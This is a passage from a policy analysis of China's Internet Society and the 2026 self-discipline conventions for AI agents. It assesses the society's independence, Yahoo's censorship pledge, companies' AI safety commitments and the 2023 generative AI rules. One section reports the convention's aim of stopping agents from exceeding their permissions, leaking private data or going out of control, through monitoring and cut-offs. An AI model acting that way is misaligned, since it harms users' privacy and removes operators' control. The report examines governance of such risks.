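About half of this list is industrial policy. Agents from different companies need common ways to register, describe what they can do and find each other if they are to work together. The convention commits its founders to developing standards for these functions. The Opinions had already called for research on registration platforms and digital identities for agents. On 17 July, after the Opinions and before the convention, CAC and other organisations proposed a global initiative on mutual trust, interconnection and interoperability of agents, according to CADE's *China proposes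 global cooperation initiative for AI agents*. The Wuzhen forum that launched the convention used the same three terms in its title.

The security measure is more detailed than anything in the coverage of ISC's convention. 崔 (2026) reported in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约*, for the official *Science and Technology Daily*, that the founders are to assess risks in advance, monitor agents as they run, control their behaviour and cut them off when something goes wrong. They are also to share information about risks and respond to them jointly. The aim is to prevent agents from exceeding their permissions, leaking private data or going out of control. However, the founders only promise to "strive" (努力) for reliable models, plug-ins and skills, so a company that used an unsafe plug-in could still say it had tried.

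The founders promise to accept supervision by industry organisations and the public, but the launch reports describe no complaints procedure, test or penalty. *智能体自律公约发布，跨系统协作重视信任与安全*, an article that DoNews (2026) reposted from the business-data company Tianyancha, sensibly suggests checking whether users know what they have authorised, whether companies keep records of agents working together, and whether someone can locate and stop a faulty operation.

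Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, told 崔 that connections between agents from different companies and platforms were still in technical trials. Some of the convention's promises therefore concern systems that hardly exist yet. This may have made the convention easier to sign, but it also gives the founders a chance to agree on security before competing designs become hard to change.

### Where the channels overlap

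The bodies overlap more in practice than their formal structure suggests. CAICT is under MIIT, but it drafted the November convention under a federation that CAC supervises. CAICT's chief engineer, Wei Ran, explained the society's convention at ISC's forum in July. Wu Hequan, ISC's former chair, was one of the experts who commented on the November convention, and he recommended checks before an agent acts, audits while it acts and tracing afterwards.

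The companies involved also overlap. Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba signed the alliance's commitments in 2024 and both ISC's convention and the Wuzhen convention in 2026. ByteDance took part in all three through its businesses, using Volcengine in 2024 and July 2026 and Douyin in November 2026. Signing several texts adds little burden for a company when the texts have similar requirements and few penalties, and it shows cooperation with bodies close to both CAC and MIIT. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence of how much effect any single text had.

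ISC's contribution was narrower. It chose to cover personal information, which isn't one of the four areas for association rules in point 13 of the Opinions, although that point also directs platforms to write fair privacy policies. It brought in consumer internet companies such as Meituan and LinkSure, neither of which was among the alliance's first signatories or the Wuzhen founders that 快科技 names. It also released a separate convention on mini-programs (small apps that run inside larger ones such as WeChat), which Tencent, Ant and Baidu signed, as TechNode also reported.

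The launch coverage doesn't indicate that ISC added a technical method, a test or any enforcement power. Wei's role suggests that ISC relied on CAICT for at least some of the expertise, but it doesn't establish who wrote the convention.

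## How independent and influential outside observers find the society

ISC's independence depends on whether it can act against the wishes of the officials above it. Its influence depends on whether it changes what companies do and whether it carries industry's views into state rules. An association could have either kind of influence without ever contradicting its ministry.

Much of the direct evidence on ISC dates from 2002 to 2012, when human rights groups, a US congressional commission and the writer Rebecca MacKinnon assessed it. They focused on censorship, not AI. The evidence on AI is recent, but it is mostly about CAICT, individual companies or the wider policy process rather than ISC.

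### Can it defy its supervisors?

MacKinnon's *Consent of the Networked* (2012) called ISC "quasi-governmental", and Human Rights Watch (2002) called it "government-affiliated". CECC's *Internet Operators in China Agree to Support Hu Jintao, Marxism, and the Party* (2006) gave the most specific description, identifying the Ministry of Information Industry as ISC's sponsor and supervisor. The later reform separating associations from government agencies may have changed that.

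The Internet Society of China calls itself non-governmental and a "link" whose tasks include supporting policymaking. Given how the state supervises associations, this description conflicts with outside observers' labels less than it may seem. The society also needs officials' trust to be of much use to its members.

The ISC's behaviour is better evidence of how independent it is than any label. On 9 April 2006, 14 large portals, including Sina, Baidu and Yahoo's Chinese site, jointly called on the industry to censor harmful information and spread President Hu Jintao's ideas. Four days later, an ISC working group issued its own proposal, telling website operators to follow the Marxist view of news and concentrate on positive propaganda. Dozens of operators in Shandong province endorsed it, and more than 20 blog hosts signed a separate ISC agreement on "civilised" internet use.

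State media presented the portals' move as spontaneous. CECC compared this account with a Washington Post report that Beijing's information office summoned executives from a dozen news sites every Friday and told them what not to publish. A trade association has no obvious commercial reason to promote Marxist journalism, so the episode is good evidence that ISC followed the Party's lead on propaganda. It is weaker evidence that ISC does so on subjects such as personal data in AI agents, where the Party may have no fixed line and ministries may disagree.

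In November 2009 MacKinnon watched Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, and executives from 19 other companies receive the "China Internet Self-Discipline Award" in Beijing. ISC officials praised them for "harmonious and healthy" development, which MacKinnon took to mean an internet free of pornography, crime and political discord. In her testimony to a US commission, *China's Information Control Practices and the Implications for the United States* (2010), she described ISC's prize as the government's own and as "China's annual censorship award for companies".

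ISC's closeness to government is not unusual among Chinese associations. The city's Party propaganda department was a sponsor of the Beijing Association of Online Media, which oversaw another self-discipline agreement in 2006. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that a research institute under MIIT, the China Center for Information Industry Development, coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the national semiconductor association. But these examples all show associations and officials working together. Testing ISC's independence would require a dispute in which ISC and its supervisors wanted different things and one side had to give way.

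### Does it change what companies do?

The argument over foreign signatories began in July 2002, when the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) reported that Yahoo's China office had signed ISC's pledge. Nearly all the other signatories appeared to be Chinese, according to CPJ's *New regulations require Internet companies to censor news* (2002). Human Rights Watch wrote to Yahoo's chief executive to object. It pointed out that the law didn't require Yahoo to sign and that the pledge never defined the "harmful information" that signatories had to remove. In a statement that August, the group's director, Kenneth Roth, warned that Yahoo would become "an agent of Chinese law enforcement" if it implemented the pledge.

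Yahoo replied that the pledge changed nothing. One of its lawyers, Greg Wrenn, argued that the restrictions on content went no further than existing Chinese law. In a 2006 letter that Human Rights Watch (2006) published, the company called the pledge "a reiteration of what was already the case". Human Rights Watch had also asked whether Yahoo signed voluntarily and whether officials had pressed it to sign, but Yahoo answered neither question in the letter.

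Yahoo's defence fits most of the pledge, although a few clauses, such as the one on refusing access to foreign websites, cite no law. The defence also implies that ISC's pledge could not change much, since it added no duties. Human Rights Watch reasonably answered that a company endorses a censorship law by volunteering for a pledge, but not by obeying the law under compulsion. That argument is about complicity, though, and would hold even if the pledge had no effect on what Yahoo removed.

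Microsoft and Google offer a rough comparison, since neither had signed by August 2006. Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom* reported that year that Yahoo's Chinese search engine censored results about as heavily as Baidu's and much more heavily than Microsoft's or Google's. In one test, researchers searched for Dongzhou, a village where police had fired on demonstrators. Yahoo's unfiltered site returned 371,000 results. Its Chinese site returned 106,000, and at least the first three pages had no links about the shooting.

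In 2002, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, *The Great Firewall of China*, had already treated Yahoo's filtering as compliance with the pledge. But the companies differed in other ways, any of which could account for the gap. Human Rights Watch's *How Multinational Internet Companies assist Government Censorship in China* explains that Yahoo had been in China since 1999 and that Alibaba had run Yahoo's Chinese business since October 2005. Microsoft and Google launched their Chinese search services only in 2006.

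In 2008 MacKinnon tried to post politically sensitive material on 15 Chinese blog services, and she reported the results in *China's Censorship 2.0* (2009). The services blocked some posts, held some for moderation, and deleted others within hours. The amount of censorship varied widely between companies, which showed how much discretion they had. Baidu, which received the self-discipline award the year after her tests, was the third strictest. MacKinnon withheld the full ranking because she feared the authorities would use it to punish the more lenient companies.

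More than 20 blog hosts had signed ISC's agreement in 2006, so the variation two years later suggests that the agreement had not produced a common standard. Confirming this would require comparing signatories with other hosts.

In her 2010 testimony, MacKinnon attributed companies' behaviour to the law. She argued that the government's "self-discipline" was what English-speaking lawyers call intermediary liability, under which a company is responsible for whatever its users post and can lose its licence if it polices them badly. She used "self-discipline" to mean the whole system, which is much broader than ISC's conventions. Companies faced the same threat whether or not they had signed those conventions.

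A defender of ISC could argue that its close ties to the government are useful, because a company has more reason to keep a promise made in front of officials who can withdraw its licence than one made to an independent association. Human Rights Watch had a similar expectation, and opposed the pledge partly because it thought Yahoo might carry it out.

The argument is plausible, but it attributes the effect to the officials and applies only to promises they care about. They cared a great deal about political content in 2006, but they may pay less attention to how long an AI agent keeps a user's passport number.

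### Do companies keep their AI commitments?

A researcher could test the alliance's 2024 commitments by listing the models that the first 17 signatories released over the following year and recording, for each model, whether the company named a safety lead, reported red-teaming and published the model's limits. Comparing these releases with the companies' earlier ones, and with those of companies that hadn't signed, would give some idea of whether signing made a difference.

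*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) draws on presentations and conversations at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Its accounts concern Chinese AI laboratories in general, so they are only indirect evidence about the alliance's signatories and ISC.

Alvin Graylin concluded that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. Developers followed government rules and already found them burdensome. Several people, who had an interest in saying so, told Graylin that US limits on chip exports left labs with fewer resources for testing. If they were right, a lab short of computing power would probably cut voluntary red-teaming before tests it had to pass for its filing. The alliance's commitments and ISC's convention on agents would then have the least effect where they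 go beyond the law.

Paul Triolo saw more progress at the same conference. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, an evaluation system that covers hundreds of benchmarks, and its director described plans to test models and agents continuously. But Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand access to another company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affected regulatory approval.

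CAICT, which promised to help verify the alliance's commitments, also evaluates models. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality and nature of evaluations by CAICT and similar institutions are sometimes unclear. If outsiders can't tell what CAICT measured, its verification gives them less reason to believe the alliance is keeping its commitments.

Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This partly solves the access problem, because outsiders can test these models without the developer's permission. Their tests may show how a model behaves, but not whether the developer tested it before release, as signatories promised to do.

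### Does it carry industry's views into state rules?

ISC has a formal role in conveying members' views to the government. Its copyright convention, in DigiChina's *China Internet Network Copyright Self-Discipline Convention*, makes the society's copyright union responsible for representing members to government departments and "reflecting the wishes and requirements of Convention members". The convention doesn't show whether officials act on those views.

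While a draft self-discipline pledge for bloggers was open for comment, the writer Maya Alexandri noted in a post collected by China Digital Times that the government seemed to have dropped mandatory real-name registration, "at least for the time being". If the pledge replaced a binding rule, blog hosts had gained a concession, but Alexandri's observation doesn't establish that ISC asked for it. The relief didn't last, because the Cybersecurity Law later required network operators to ask users for identity information, as Kawashima (2025) notes in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a study of how China balances AI regulation and innovation.

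Businesses have occasionally changed ministry policy. In 2009 MIIT ordered that every computer sold in China from 1 July come with a filtering program called Green Dam. Researchers found that it blocked political and religious content, logged what users did and left computers open to attack. The US computer industry unanimously opposed the order, the US government protested, and MIIT made the software voluntary on the eve of the deadline. MacKinnon's *Networked Authoritarianism in China and Beyond* (2010) attributes the reversal to pressure from the industry and the US government, and doesn't mention ISC in connection with it. Few Chinese companies could call on a foreign government for help, so the case is a poor guide to ordinary lobbying.

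#### The 2023 changes to the generative AI measures

CAC's rules on generative AI are a better test. CAC published a strict draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It approved the final version, the Interim Measures, on 23 May and published it on 10 July. Kawashima compared the two texts clause by clause and found that the final version favoured innovation much more than the draft did.

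| Subject | April draft | July measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of AI for public services | Public services only; research and internal use exempt |
| Accuracy of output | Providers must ensure it | Providers must improve it, in ways suited to the type of service |
| Training data | Providers guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers work to improve these qualities |
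| Information for regulators | Duty to supply it | Duty to explain data and algorithms during inspections |
| Over-reliance on AI | Prevent it among all users | Prevent it among minors |

The change on accuracy mattered most to developers. Generative models sometimes produce false statements, so a strict reading of the draft could have kept every such model off the market. The final text kept some duties, including security assessment, algorithm filing and the labelling of AI-generated content, and made one stricter by also requiring developers to build on lawfully obtained base models.

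Kawashima infers that AI developers and other government departments pushed back hard against the draft, and identifies two public critics. Both spoke at a Renmin University conference about two weeks after the draft came out. Wu Mengyi, a vice-president of Baidu, argued that the accuracy rule conflicted with how generative AI works, and that regulators should begin with illegal uses instead. Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at CAICT, criticised a blanket demand for truthful data and output on similar grounds. The final measures relaxed both rules.

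The changes closely match the complaints, which shows that the critics' view prevailed, but the critics may not have caused the changes. On 28 April the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to general-purpose AI, an environment that favours innovation, and the prevention of risks. Kawashima thinks the changes probably followed from that decision. Other departments also had a chance to argue for changes. CAC issued the draft alone, but MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission were among the bodies that issued the final text. That text has a new clause letting each department supervise AI within its own field.

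ISC plays no role in Kawashima's explanation. It could have commented during the consultation or spoken privately to MIIT, but the documented criticism came from a company speaking for itself and from an engineer at the ministry's research institute. Large companies evidently don't need ISC to make their objections heard. Smaller companies may depend more on an association, though the 2023 case offers no evidence either way.

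The political scientist Yongnian Zheng's work, as summarised by MacKinnon, helps explain why the critics succeeded. Zheng found that online campaigns in China can succeed when they target specific policies on which parts of the government disagree, but fail when they challenge Party rule. Zheng was writing about activists, not trade groups, but the 2023 changes follow the same pattern. Developers won concessions on accuracy and research, where other departments had reason to support them, while the bans on political content stayed. TC260's later requirements also bar developers from training on a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful.

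Industry's influence also depends on the Party's priorities at the time. In 2021 regulators brought tough antitrust cases against Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan. They eased off in 2022, after the economy and the stock market had weakened, and Kawashima sees the 2023 measures as part of the same shift. ISC existed throughout, so its presence can't explain why officials became more accommodating.

#### Who else shapes AI rules

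According to Singer and colleagues, academics are often the main channels for policy ideas in China. They supply technical knowledge and foreign experience, and some advise senior leaders directly. Xue Lan, an expert in the CnAISDA network, is an important outside adviser to the State Council.

A proposed AI law that scholars published in March 2024 is an example of this route. Its 96 articles call for public computing infrastructure, support for open-source development and tax relief for AI companies. Kawashima lists seven institutions behind the draft: six university law schools and research centres, and CAICT. Although it was an expert proposal rather than a government bill, it put ideas that suited the industry into detailed legal form. ISC is not on the list, but the list would not show any informal contact between ISC's leaders and their former colleagues in the ministry.
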